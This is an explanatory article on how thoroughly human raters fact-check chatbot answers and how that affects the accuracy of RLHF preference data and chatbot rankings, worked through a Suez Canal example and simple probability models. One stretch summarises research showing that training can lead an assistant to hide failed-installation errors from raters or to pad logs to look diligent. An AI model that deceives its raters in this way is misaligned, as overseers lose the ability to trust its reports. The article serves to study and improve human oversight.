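# How thorough fact-checking by human raters affects the accuracy of chatbot preference data

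## What raters judge and what it means to check an answer

A language model, the program underneath a chatbot, first learns to continue text, but that skill alone makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore pay people, called raters, to compare its answers, and they adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Raters also compare answers from finished chatbots to decide which chatbot ranks higher. Research papers also call raters annotators, labellers or evaluators.

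A rater who does not check the facts can easily choose a well-written answer with a mistake in it over a duller answer without one. Checking would prevent some of those choices, but it takes time that somebody has to pay for. Whether it is worth the expense depends on how much it changes raters' choices, which is hard to discuss without first establishing what they choose between and what "checking" involves.

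### Making a preference label

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, collected its early labels. A rater typed a message, read two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued, so a typical dialogue produced about four comparisons. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike, regardless of strength.

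OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produced more preference labels from each prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair is a preference label unless the rater marked it as a tie.

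The labels then train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r$. The difference between two such numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the raters' choices. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters don't score the answers in the last step, so if the reward model has learned to give confident errors high scores, no rater corrects them.

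Chatbot rankings use the same formula, with one score per chatbot instead of one per answer. The best-known ranking comes from a public website, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at more than 3 million votes. The voters are unpaid and decide for themselves how much to check.

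In both uses, the label doesn't record whether an answer is true. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer. Both answers may be wrong, and a model can still learn something from the comparison.

### Claims, answers and preferences

Suppose a user asks for a short history of the Suez Canal. Answer A is fluent and makes ten claims:

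1. The canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea.
2. Ferdinand de Lesseps led the project.
3. He founded the canal company in 1858.
4. Digging began in 1859.
5. The canal opened in 1869.
6. It spared ships between Europe and Asia the voyage around Africa.
7. Britain bought the Egyptian ruler's shares in the company in 1882.
8. Egypt nationalised the company in 1956.
9. Britain, France and Israel then invaded.
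10. The canal was closed from 1967 to 1975.

Claim 7 has the wrong year. Britain bought the shares in 1875 and occupied Egypt in 1882. Answer B covers the same events in stiff, repetitive sentences. It mentions the sale of the shares without a year, and everything in it is true.

The narrowest judgement a rater can make about these answers is whether a claim is true, and raters can usually settle that with a good source. Nine of the ten claims in Answer A pass this check.

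Whether Answer A is accurate as a whole depends on how its claims are combined into one score. By share of true claims, it scores 90%. *REPA* (2025), a project on Russian-language chatbot answers, used a much harsher rule. One error of a given type was enough for a rater to mark the answer as poor on that type, and further errors made no difference. The choice of rule can matter a good deal. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its answers had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate for o3 was therefore nearly three times as high by the first measure and more than four times as high by the second.

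Judging which answer is better overall is broader still, because raters must weigh accuracy against clarity, completeness and tone. Raters comparing the same pair can properly reach different verdicts if their instructions differ. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even in those evaluations, an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful could win if the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. A rater who knew about the false date could defend choosing Answer A under that exception. The raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could not, because correctness came first and fluency was only a tiebreaker. The rest of the example assumes that correctness comes first, so Answer B is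 the right choice.

Raters do not keep these judgements apart very well. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of raters score answers for overall quality from 1 to 5 and a different group mark specific errors in the same answers. Factual errors lowered the overall scores, but by much less than a refusal to answer did. The researchers suggest that raters look for shortcuts, and fluency is quicker to judge than truth. Raters also seem to find more errors in answers they dislike. When the researchers slipped in answers written for a different prompt, raters marked those answers as factually wrong more often, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

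### A ladder of checking depth

Checking depth is how much a rater does to verify an answer: the share of claims checked, the sources consulted and the time spent. It varies continuously, but five levels are enough to describe most rating work. The table shows what a typical non-specialist might notice at each level in the Suez example.

| Rung | What the rater does | What the rater notices in Answer A | Likely choice |
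|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading only | Judges both answers as pieces of writing | Good prose, exact dates, no contradictions | A |
| 2. Memory | Compares the claims with what they already know | 1869 and 1956 look right; 1882 sounds plausible as a British date in Egypt | A |
| 3. One quick search | Looks up one fact, probably the opening of the canal | 1869 is correct, which makes the other dates look safer too | A, unless the page also mentions 1875 |
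| 4. Claim by claim | Finds a source for each claim | Claim 7 is wrong | B |
| 5. Several trained people | Each does the work of rung 4 alone, then they compare results | Claim 7 is wrong, and a slip by one checker comes to light | B |

The rungs measure effort, and more effort does not always mean more errors found. A historian of Egypt working from memory would find more errors than most people using a search engine. The other answer can also help a rater find errors. If Answer B had given the year 1875, a rater on the bottom rung could have noticed that the two dates conflicted and known where to look.

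Much of the early data for RLHF comes from raters who did little or no fact-checking. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The raters often preferred replies containing broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, told raters not to consult outside sources, so they had to judge from the texts and what they already knew. The researchers took 266 common misconceptions and paired a text correcting each one with a persuasive text endorsing it. Five raters judged each pair, which gave 1,330 choices. Raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false text as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

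On the higher rungs, readers can easily mistake permission to check for actual checking. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), raters could use search engines and several leading chatbots, and for pairs with an objective answer, an AI model did a first round of verification before the rater began. This description doesn't show how many claims a person looked into. Chiang and colleagues went further and asked graduate students to fact-check 160 pairs of Arena answers carefully, using resources such as a search engine. Each pair took three to five minutes on average. If each answer in a pair made ten claims, that would be 9 to 15 seconds per claim, too little to open and read a source for every one. Work of this kind falls somewhere between the third and fourth rungs.

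The more thorough forms of checking appear mostly in research on single claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three raters read a question and the full answer, inspected candidate evidence and labelled the individual claims. They also recorded the web address and passage behind each verdict. When one rater had found evidence and another had not, the verdict backed by evidence was used. Two more people then relabelled a sample of 50 claims, and both of their labels matched the original label on 94% of them. They worked from the passages the original raters had used, so the test measured whether people interpreted the evidence the same way, but not whether they would have found it.

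Some projects give raters the correct answer so they don't have to research it themselves, as in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. Someone has to check the answer beforehand, which is only possible for prompts with a known answer.

How closely raters check answers can also affect some verdicts more than others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of chatbots that had not changed. In their model, a voter rejects both answers when neither seems to reach some minimum quality, and perceived quality depends partly on how closely the voter looks. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed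 flat. The data do not distinguish closer scrutiny from higher standards, or record whether anyone looked up a fact. But if scrutiny increased, it made voters reject more pairs of answers without changing which chatbot they favoured.

### Measuring the quality of labels

To identify raters' mistakes, a study compares their labels with reference labels, which are the judgements it treats as correct. Reference labels usually come from more careful or better trained checkers. Label accuracy is the share of raters' labels that match the reference labels. The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct.

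Label accuracy can be high even when the false acceptance rate is also high. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error, and a rater approves all 80 correct answers and 15 of the 20 faulty ones. Label accuracy is 85%, but the false acceptance rate is 75%. A rater who approved all 100 answers without reading them would have a label accuracy of 80%.

Raters who compare two answers don't accept or reject either one outright, so the measures need adapting. Sharma and colleagues always paired a truthful answer with a false one, and defined a rater's accuracy as the share of choices that went to the truthful answer. Choices of the false answer are the closest equivalent to false acceptances.

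Many studies have no reference labels and report agreement between raters instead. In its simplest form this is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% among the raters who produced their training data, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% between their raters and Anthropic's own researchers. Two people flipping coins over a pair of answers would agree half the time, so some studies correct for chance. With $p$ for raw agreement and $k$ for the number of options, one common correction is

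$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

which turns 75% agreement on a two-way choice into 0.5.

Raters can disagree without anyone having the facts wrong. The fact-checking students in the study by Chiang and colleagues agreed with each other on 89.8% of pairs in one set and 79.4% in another, and the researchers attributed most of the remaining disagreement to prompts without a single right answer. People also sometimes change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small, and participants were asked which answer they would personally like to receive.

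High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. If three raters only read the answers in the Suez pair and all choose Answer A, agreement is 100% but label accuracy is zero. The majority label, the judgement most raters gave, is also wrong. Adding 30 more raters who also only read the answers would probably not correct it, because the smooth prose and plausible date would mislead them in the same way.

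Something like this happened in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Chance-corrected agreement between raters on whether an answer contained a factual error was 0.64, which the researchers considered good. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers carefully marked a subset of answers themselves and found more factual errors than the raters had. The gap was wider for answers written in an assertive tone. The researchers concede that their own marking is not strictly unbiased. Still, a shared trust in confident writing would explain how raters can miss the same errors.

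Raters can also agree on errors that do not exist. For *M4FC* (2025), pairs of online raters reviewed details that an AI model had extracted from fact-checking articles, such as the date of a claim. A detail counted as wrong only if both raters rejected it, and by that test 13.8% of the dates were wrong. The researchers then compared every label in their test set with the original articles and found that 0.7% were wholly or partly incorrect. They concluded that the raters had overestimated the number of errors, and they give examples of correct labels that both raters had rejected. The two figures cover different samples, and the material was published journalism, not chatbot answers.

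## A simple model of how a missed error becomes a wrong preference

A calculation shows how the number of claims a rater checks could affect which answer they choose. It uses a pair like the one about the Suez Canal, in which one answer is entirely correct and the other makes $k$ claims, exactly one of them false. Correctness comes first, so the rater should choose the correct answer. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of real raters' behavior.

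### From claims checked to label accuracy

The rater picks $c$ of the $k$ claims in the faulty answer at random and looks them up. The false claim is among them with probability $c/k$. Looking it up may not be enough, since the rater could land on a poor source or misread a good one, so let $q$ be the probability that they recognise the false claim once they check it. The chance of detecting the error is then

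$$d = \frac{qc}{k}$$

A rater who finds the error chooses the correct answer. A rater who misses it has two answers that both seem true, and chooses on style. Let $a$ be the probability that this choice happens to fall on the correct answer. Adding the two routes to a correct label gives

$$\text{label accuracy} = d + (1-d)a$$

Suppose the faulty answer makes ten claims, the rater recognises the false one 80% of the time when they check it, and the correct answer wins on style 40% of the time. With $k=10$, $q=0.8$ and $a=0.4$, the results are:

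| Claims checked | Chance of finding the error | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 40% | 64% |
| 10 | 80% | 88% |

Each extra claim a rater checks raises label accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. A rater who checks two claims is still right slightly less than half the time, and checking a third raises accuracy to 54.4%. Even checking all ten leaves 12% of labels wrong, because the rater sometimes looks up the false claim, fails to recognise that it is false and then prefers the faulty answer for its style.

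Each claim checked raises label accuracy by $q(1-a)/k$, so checking helps more when style is more misleading. If $a$ were 0.2, each check would add 6.4 percentage points, but if $a$ were 0.7, it would add only 2.4. Each check adds less in a longer answer. If an answer had 30 claims, checking five of them would bring label accuracy to only 48%.

Real raters do not pick claims to check at random. A rater in a hurry will probably look up the most prominent fact, such as the year the canal opened. A chatbot is less likely to get that fact wrong, so this rater will find fewer errors than the formula predicts, while a rater who is good at spotting odd claims will find more.

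### Why the style vote can favour the wrong answer

If both answers are equally well written, a rater who has missed the error has no reason to prefer either, so $a$ is one half. It is lower if the faulty answer reads better and higher if the faulty answer reads worse. In the Suez pair, Answer A reads more smoothly, and its wrong year for the share sale makes it look more informative to a rater who doesn't know the date. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers, which it calls "confidence bias", among the common errors in preference data and gives fact-checking as one remedy.

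The value of $a$ may also change as the rater checks more. Someone who has confirmed five dates in Answer A may trust the remaining claims more than someone who has confirmed none. If five successful checks lowered $a$ from 0.4 to 0.3, label accuracy would be 58% instead of 64%. Raters' prior beliefs may matter too. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about what an AI agent could do, although the theory concerns agents that act in steps, not written answers.

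A report from May 2026 suggests that $a$ could be low for questions about the news. The startup Forum AI collected 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% had at least one factual error. Many of the errors were small and precise, such as a stock price off by a few dollars. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company said the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were "the most likely to contain buried factual errors". If that is right, a rater who compares a true answer with a false one and judges by polish will tend to pick the false one.

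There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Forum AI offers expert evaluation of AI systems and expert-written content to fill the gaps it finds, so it benefits commercially when chatbots look unreliable. The grader was an AI model, which the company adjusted until it agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The launch post doesn't give error rates for more and less polished answers. Its closest evidence is a comparison between chatbots, in which Claude had the best average score for source quality but 41% of its answers contained an error, against 9% for ChatGPT. Polished answers may also just be longer, with more claims that could be wrong. Most importantly, the study graded single answers and did not ask anyone to choose between two, so it cannot be used to estimate $a$. Experiments that vary an answer's tone and measure what raters miss are a better guide.

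### False alarms and errors in both answers

The formula assumes that raters never reject a true claim, but they sometimes do, as the reviewers in the *M4FC* project showed. Suppose a rater who checks the correct answer has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each claim. The chance of at least one false alarm is 6% after two claims and 26% after ten. Deeper checking therefore produces more false alarms as well as finding more real errors, and a rater who believes both answers contain errors may choose between them on style. Label accuracy would then rise more slowly than in the table.

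Raters can also teach a model bad habits by seeing errors that aren't there. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an AI assistant that installs software for a rater who sees only a log of its work. By default, a successful installation leaves no message in the log, so a rater who is too sceptical assumes the assistant skipped the job. Training then favours an assistant that produces long logs to prove it did the work, even though the rater would prefer not to read them. A chatbot whose raters reject true claims too readily might similarly learn to pad its answers with evidence.

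When both answers contain errors, finding one of them can lead a rater to prefer the worse answer. Suppose Answer A has two errors and Answer B has one, all equally serious, and the rater has an independent 40% chance of finding each. The rater finds more errors in A 45% of the time, more in B 14% of the time, and equal numbers 41% of the time. If the rater decides ties on style, and style favours B 40% of the time, the preference label is correct 61% of the time. In the 14% of cases where the rater finds only B's error, they choose the worse answer because of a real mistake in the better one.

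### Uneven checking

A rater who checks one answer more thoroughly than the other can end up with a biased preference, even if they judge every claim correctly. For example, two equally good answers might each make ten claims, one of them false. The rater checks eight claims in the first answer but, short of time, only two in the second. With $q=0.8$, they find the error in the first answer 64% of the time and the error in the second 16% of the time. They find an error only in the first answer in 54% of cases, and only in the second in 6%.

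The bias can outweigh a real difference in quality. If the second answer had two false claims, the rater would find 0.32 errors in it on average, still half as many as in the first. Dividing the errors found by the number of claims checked corrects this on average, but a rate based on two claims is very unstable. Checking the same number of claims in both answers is simpler.

That is harder when one answer is easier to check. A rater can look up exact dates and links but can check very little in a vague sentence. Answer B leaves out the year Britain bought the canal shares, so raters can't find an error there. If raters check whatever is easiest and don't mark answers down for missing detail, they may reward vagueness.

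Evidence on attention offers a partial counterexample, in which closer attention went with a more favourable verdict rather than a harsher one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People tended to choose the bar they had looked at for longer. When the choice was otherwise even, an extra second of looking at one bar went with about a 71% chance of choosing it. But the bars contained no false claims to discover, and people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it.

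Differences in attention from one pair to the next cause another problem, which Xing demonstrates with three items, here called answers X, Y and Z, from best to worst. Y's advantage over Z is easy to see, but X's advantages are hard to notice. In one version of the example, with 100 raters for each pair, about 60 prefer X to Y, 60 prefer X to Z and 88 prefer Y to Z. The majority label is correct for all three pairs. But Y has 128 wins in total to X's 120, so the formula behind reward models and chatbot rankings puts Y first.

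If attention varies like this, no set of single scores should fit people's votes perfectly. Xing looked for such a misfit in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Single scores could not reproduce about 4.2% of the variation in the results, whereas chance alone would produce a misfit of 2.5% on average. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Combining votes from different people on different prompts could also have caused the misfit, so the result is compatible with uneven attention but is weak evidence for it.

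### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Much of the research on faulty preference labels assumes that they are wrong at random. Suppose careful raters would prefer an answer with probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $e$. The answer gets a label in its favour when a true win survives or a true loss flips:

$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e$$

With $p=0.7$ and $e=0.2$, the observed preference is 62%. The flips weaken the preference but don't reverse it. This holds for any $e$ below one half, so enough labels will still show which answer is better.

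*ROPO* (2024), which proposes a training method for noisy preferences, describes random, symmetric flipping as the standard assumption. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same formula by modelling inattentive raters. Each rater judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin, so the flip rate is $e=(1-\eta)/2$. A rater who is careful with 60% of pairs has a flip rate of 20%. This is the claim-checking model with $a$ set to one half, so careless raters add noise but do not favour the faulty answer.

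Random flips are also fairly easy to handle. If developers know $e$, they can subtract it from the observed preference and divide by $1-2e$ to recover $p$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that applies a similar correction, which fails only when $e$ reaches one half, at which point the labels contain no information. Even without a correction, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels had flipped.

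Mistakes caused by style are different because raters tend to make them in the same direction. Without any checking, 60% of the labels in the worked example favour the faulty answer. A reward model trained on them will learn to score that answer higher, and collecting more labels only makes the result look more certain. If raters choose independently, a majority vote of 11 raters is correct 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2% of the time. If each rater checks five claims first, those figures rise to 83% and over 99%. The choice between adding raters and checking more thoroughly therefore depends on whether individual raters are right more or less than half the time.

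An acceptable average error rate can hide this problem. For example, a dataset might consist of 80% straightforward pairs, with labels that are 90% accurate, and 20% pairs like the Suez one, with labels that are 40% accurate. The overall error rate would be 20%, which is at the top of the range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for most real preference data. But applying the standard correction with $e=0.2$ to the Suez-like pairs would strengthen the wrong preference, because it would lower the observed preference for the correct answer from 40% to 33%.

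Some newer work drops the assumption of a uniform error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the content and on how the two answers relate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also treats errors as specific to each item, and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, are noisy. This statistical estimate doesn't show how many of those labels rewarded a factual error.

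Xing includes style and attention in a single formula:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = s + \beta\Delta$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a rater chooses the better answer, $\Delta$ is how much better it would seem after full consideration, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and $s$ is the effect of style, which is negative when the worse answer reads better. Suppose $\Delta=2$ and $s=-1$. Raters then choose the better answer 35% of the time when $\beta=0.2$ and 65% of the time when $\beta=0.8$, so a change in attention alone can reverse the majority preference.

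The formula also shows why an even split between raters is hard to interpret. The labels alone can't show whether the answers are about equally good or one is much better for reasons that few raters noticed. If style plays no part, more labels can make up for low attention, but halving $\beta$ roughly quadruples the number needed to identify the better answer. If style outweighs the difference that raters notice, collecting more labels won't identify the better answer.

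Evidence from value judgements suggests that rater error often runs in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied ratings of single items in two datasets and found that inconsistent raters did more than add noise. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is more a matter of opinion than the date of a share sale is, so the effect may be a different size for factual errors.

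However, a systematic mistake doesn't always reverse a preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), raters' labels recorded how strongly they preferred an answer. A consistent shift in how raters used the scale barely affected the reward models, while random labels did more damage. A rater who exaggerates every preference still puts the answers in the right order, but style can favour one answer in a pair strongly enough to change the order.

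Developers can try to identify unreliable raters and give their labels less weight. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses only the comparisons to jointly estimate both the quality of the answers and the competence of the raters. This should help if most raters are right and a few are careless. But if most raters believe the same polished error, the one person who looked it up will disagree with them, and this kind of method could rate that person as unreliable.

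Another option is to model what raters could see. Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF favours whatever looks best to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons. In a second software example, an assistant can hide the error message from a failed installation. A log with no message could mean a hidden failure or an installation that the assistant never attempted. If raters think the second explanation is likely enough, the assistant learns to hide its errors. When the researchers gave the training procedure an exact description of the raters' beliefs, it produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulated tests. In the other, the assistant kept hiding errors because the raters' choices did not contain enough information to distinguish an honest success from one with suppressed error messages.

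## Comparing quick judgements with careful ones

One input to the model is the number of errors raters miss. Researchers can measure this by giving the same answers to ordinary raters and to more careful checkers, then counting the errors that only the checkers found. This shows how many errors quick judgements miss and in which kinds of answer, but not whether more checking by ordinary raters would close the gap. Careful checkers often know the subject better or have more training, so they would probably keep some of their advantage even if ordinary raters had unlimited time. The comparison also assumes that the careful checkers are right, which is not always true.

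Most of these studies concern single answers or claims. A rater who misses an error in one answer may still prefer the correct answer for another reason, so the rate of missed errors is not the same as the rate of wrong preference labels.

### Errors that crowd raters missed

Hosking and colleagues ran two studies in 2023, using chatbots that are now obsolete. Four chatbots wrote most of the 900 texts in the first study, and people wrote the rest. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions or how-to instructions. One group of paid online raters gave overall scores using whatever criteria they thought important, and another group looked for ten types of error. Raters saw two texts at a time but judged each one separately, so the results are about single answers.

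The raters who marked errors agreed much more closely about refusals to answer than about factual errors, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.94 compared with 0.64. A refusal is obvious to anyone who reads the answer, but finding a factual error may take research. Inattention doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because when the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, raters scored it below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time.

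The researchers then estimated how many points each type of error took off the overall score. Six of the ten types made a difference, and the other four appeared in fewer than 1% of texts. The small effect of factual errors compared with refusals, described earlier, could mean that the raters giving overall scores didn't notice factual errors or didn't mind them much. But the estimate relies on the other group's marks, which were less consistent for facts than for refusals. Inconsistent marks tend to make an effect look smaller than it is, which may explain part of the difference.

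The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, which followed the errors more closely than the first group's scores did. The researchers conclude that looking for specific errors primes people to give them more weight. If so, developers could make preference labels more sensitive to facts just by asking raters to list errors before choosing. But the evidence is weak because the same raters gave the scores and marked the errors. A rater who disliked a text could have scored it low and also been readier to mark it as wrong.

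In the second study, the researchers varied the style of 1,500 answers by giving the chatbot hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and unsure, or to use simple or complex language. The raters who marked errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully marked 300 examples for each error type themselves, to use as reference labels. The table shows how often each group found an error, excluding refusals. A "mismatch with the prompt" means the answer misrepresented something in the user's request, such as a detail from the news article it was summarising.

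| Style the chatbot was told to use | Factual error, raters | Factual error, researchers | Mismatch with the prompt, raters | Mismatch with the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The raters and the researchers ranked the three styles in opposite orders. Raters found the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, yet raters marked them as wrong most often. Random mistakes would blur the differences between styles but probably would not reverse them. The raters therefore seem to share a tendency to make the same mistakes, which adding more raters cannot correct.

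If the answers that the researchers marked were typical, these figures give a rough false acceptance rate. Even if every error the raters reported was real, they missed at least 79% of the faulty answers written without a style instruction, at least 91% of the faulty assertive answers and at least 43% of the faulty cautious ones. In the earlier model, a rater who checks a false claim recognises it 80% of the time, so finding 21% of errors means checking about a quarter of claims.

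The raters may have found so few errors because they worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for marking the errors in a pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the prompt, which could include a whole news article, read both answers and look for several types of error in each. Few raters could have looked up many facts, whatever their instructions were.

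Lack of searching is only part of the explanation. Raters also missed most of the mismatches with the prompt in assertive answers, and they could have found those by rereading the text in front of them. The way the researchers combined marks probably lowered the raters' totals too. The first study used the most common verdict among four raters, and the second had a similar setup. If one rater looked up a fact and the other three did not, the error that rater found would not be counted.

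The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. If the researchers split their 300 examples evenly among the five styles, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is only seven or eight answers. The researchers also suspected that assertive writing would mislead people, and they could hardly avoid noticing an answer's tone while marking it, so they may have searched assertive answers harder for errors.

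Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Different people rated the two qualities, so the correlation can't come from individual raters giving the same answer high marks for everything. But it doesn't show that assertiveness causes high scores. A chatbot that knows the subject may write an answer that is both better and more confident, or raters may rate an answer as more assertive because it seems good. Refusals could also contribute, because they sound hesitant and don't help the user. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

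Comparing answers written under different instructions gives somewhat better evidence, because the researchers chose the style. The assertive instruction raised scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest scores. But the instructions changed the content and length of the answers as well as their tone. A cleaner test would keep the claims the same and change only the wording.

### Checking who was right

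When two sets of labels disagree, a third party can examine the disputed items and decide between them. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 640 items from four existing datasets. Each item pairs a source text with a shorter text, and the label records whether the source supports everything in the shorter one. The task tests careful reading, and raters don't need to search for evidence. A group of language models relabelled the items and disagreed with the original label on about 182 of them. Two of the researchers then judged those items independently, without seeing either label, and discussed any differences.

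They sided with the models in about 84 of the 182 disputes, or 46%. The share ranged from about 28% for paraphrases to 62% for dialogue. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Disagreement with an AI checker is therefore a useful sign that a label needs another look, but replacing disputed labels automatically would have introduced more errors than it removed, unless the developers had replaced only those where the models were confident.

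Some disputes were about small points of wording. In one, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the shorter text read "She is the nominee in 2016." The sentence was originally labelled unsupported, but the researchers considered it supported. A strict reader might object to the unexplained "she" or the present tense, so even a careful second opinion can depend on how literally people read.

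Rechecking only the items on which the models and the original raters disagreed saves a lot of work, but it biases the result. If both made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed. With only two possible labels, each correction also turned an apparent model error into a correct answer, so corrections could only raise the models' score. Across the four datasets, the models matched 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones. Some of that improvement is real, because many of the original labels were wrong. To find out how much, the researchers would also have had to recheck a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

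The same problem would affect a study of preference labels. Suppose an AI checker and a hurried rater both choose the smoother of two answers about the Suez Canal, even though it is less accurate. Because they agree, the answers never reach the careful checkers, and the study counts the wrong label as correct.

### How researchers make reference labels

Reference labels need a procedure for finding evidence, judging it and settling disagreements. The 2026 paper *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* describes one in detail. It covers 1,913 claims taken from chatbots' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. For each claim, a language model wrote a search query, and the researchers kept up to ten of the resulting web pages, all from an approved list of websites, including those of government bodies, universities, news organisations and listed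 companies. Three professional raters then judged every claim independently, spending about three minutes on each. The crowd raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues typically spent less time than that on two whole answers.

A rater could label a claim as supported, refuted or not settled by the available pages. The researchers merged the three judgements with fixed rules:

- If some raters reached a verdict and others found too little evidence, the verdict won.
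- If raters disagreed about whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim, the majority won.
- A claim counted as impossible to evaluate, for example because it expressed a value judgement, only if all three raters thought so.

These rules settled 98% of the labels, and two further people discussed the rest.

The first rule makes sense when evidence is hard to find. If each rater has a 50% chance of finding the decisive passage, at least one of the three will find it 88% of the time, while a majority will find it only half the time. But the rule also gives a single misreading more influence. If the pages don't settle a claim and each rater has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking they do, the merged label will be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% under a majority vote. Which rule is better depends on whether raters are more likely to overlook evidence or to misread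 it.

The search can also lead raters to a wrong label. Raters read the pages in a fixed order and stopped once they could reach a verdict, so they could miss a contradiction on a later page. The researchers excluded PDF files because they would have taken too long to read, although official reports often come in that format. Raters left 29% of the claims unsettled, even though nearly every claim had at least one page to inspect. They marked a claim that something had not happened as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event, so a poor search could make a false claim of this kind look true.

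The relabelling of 50 claims described earlier was a limited test of these labels. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims, but with so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%. The two new raters also saw only the original passage, so they would have confirmed any mistake in it, such as a wrong year for the purchase of the Suez Canal shares. A stronger test would give the new raters only the claim and have them find their own sources.

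Other projects put more effort into finding evidence. For *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ten students and academics familiar with fact-checking judged claims from ChatGPT's answers. Software gave them initial evidence, and they searched for more if it wasn't enough. When partners disagreed, they talked until they reached a consensus. Discussion can reveal an overlooked source, but the consensus may also reflect which partner argued better, so it helps to keep each partner's original judgement.

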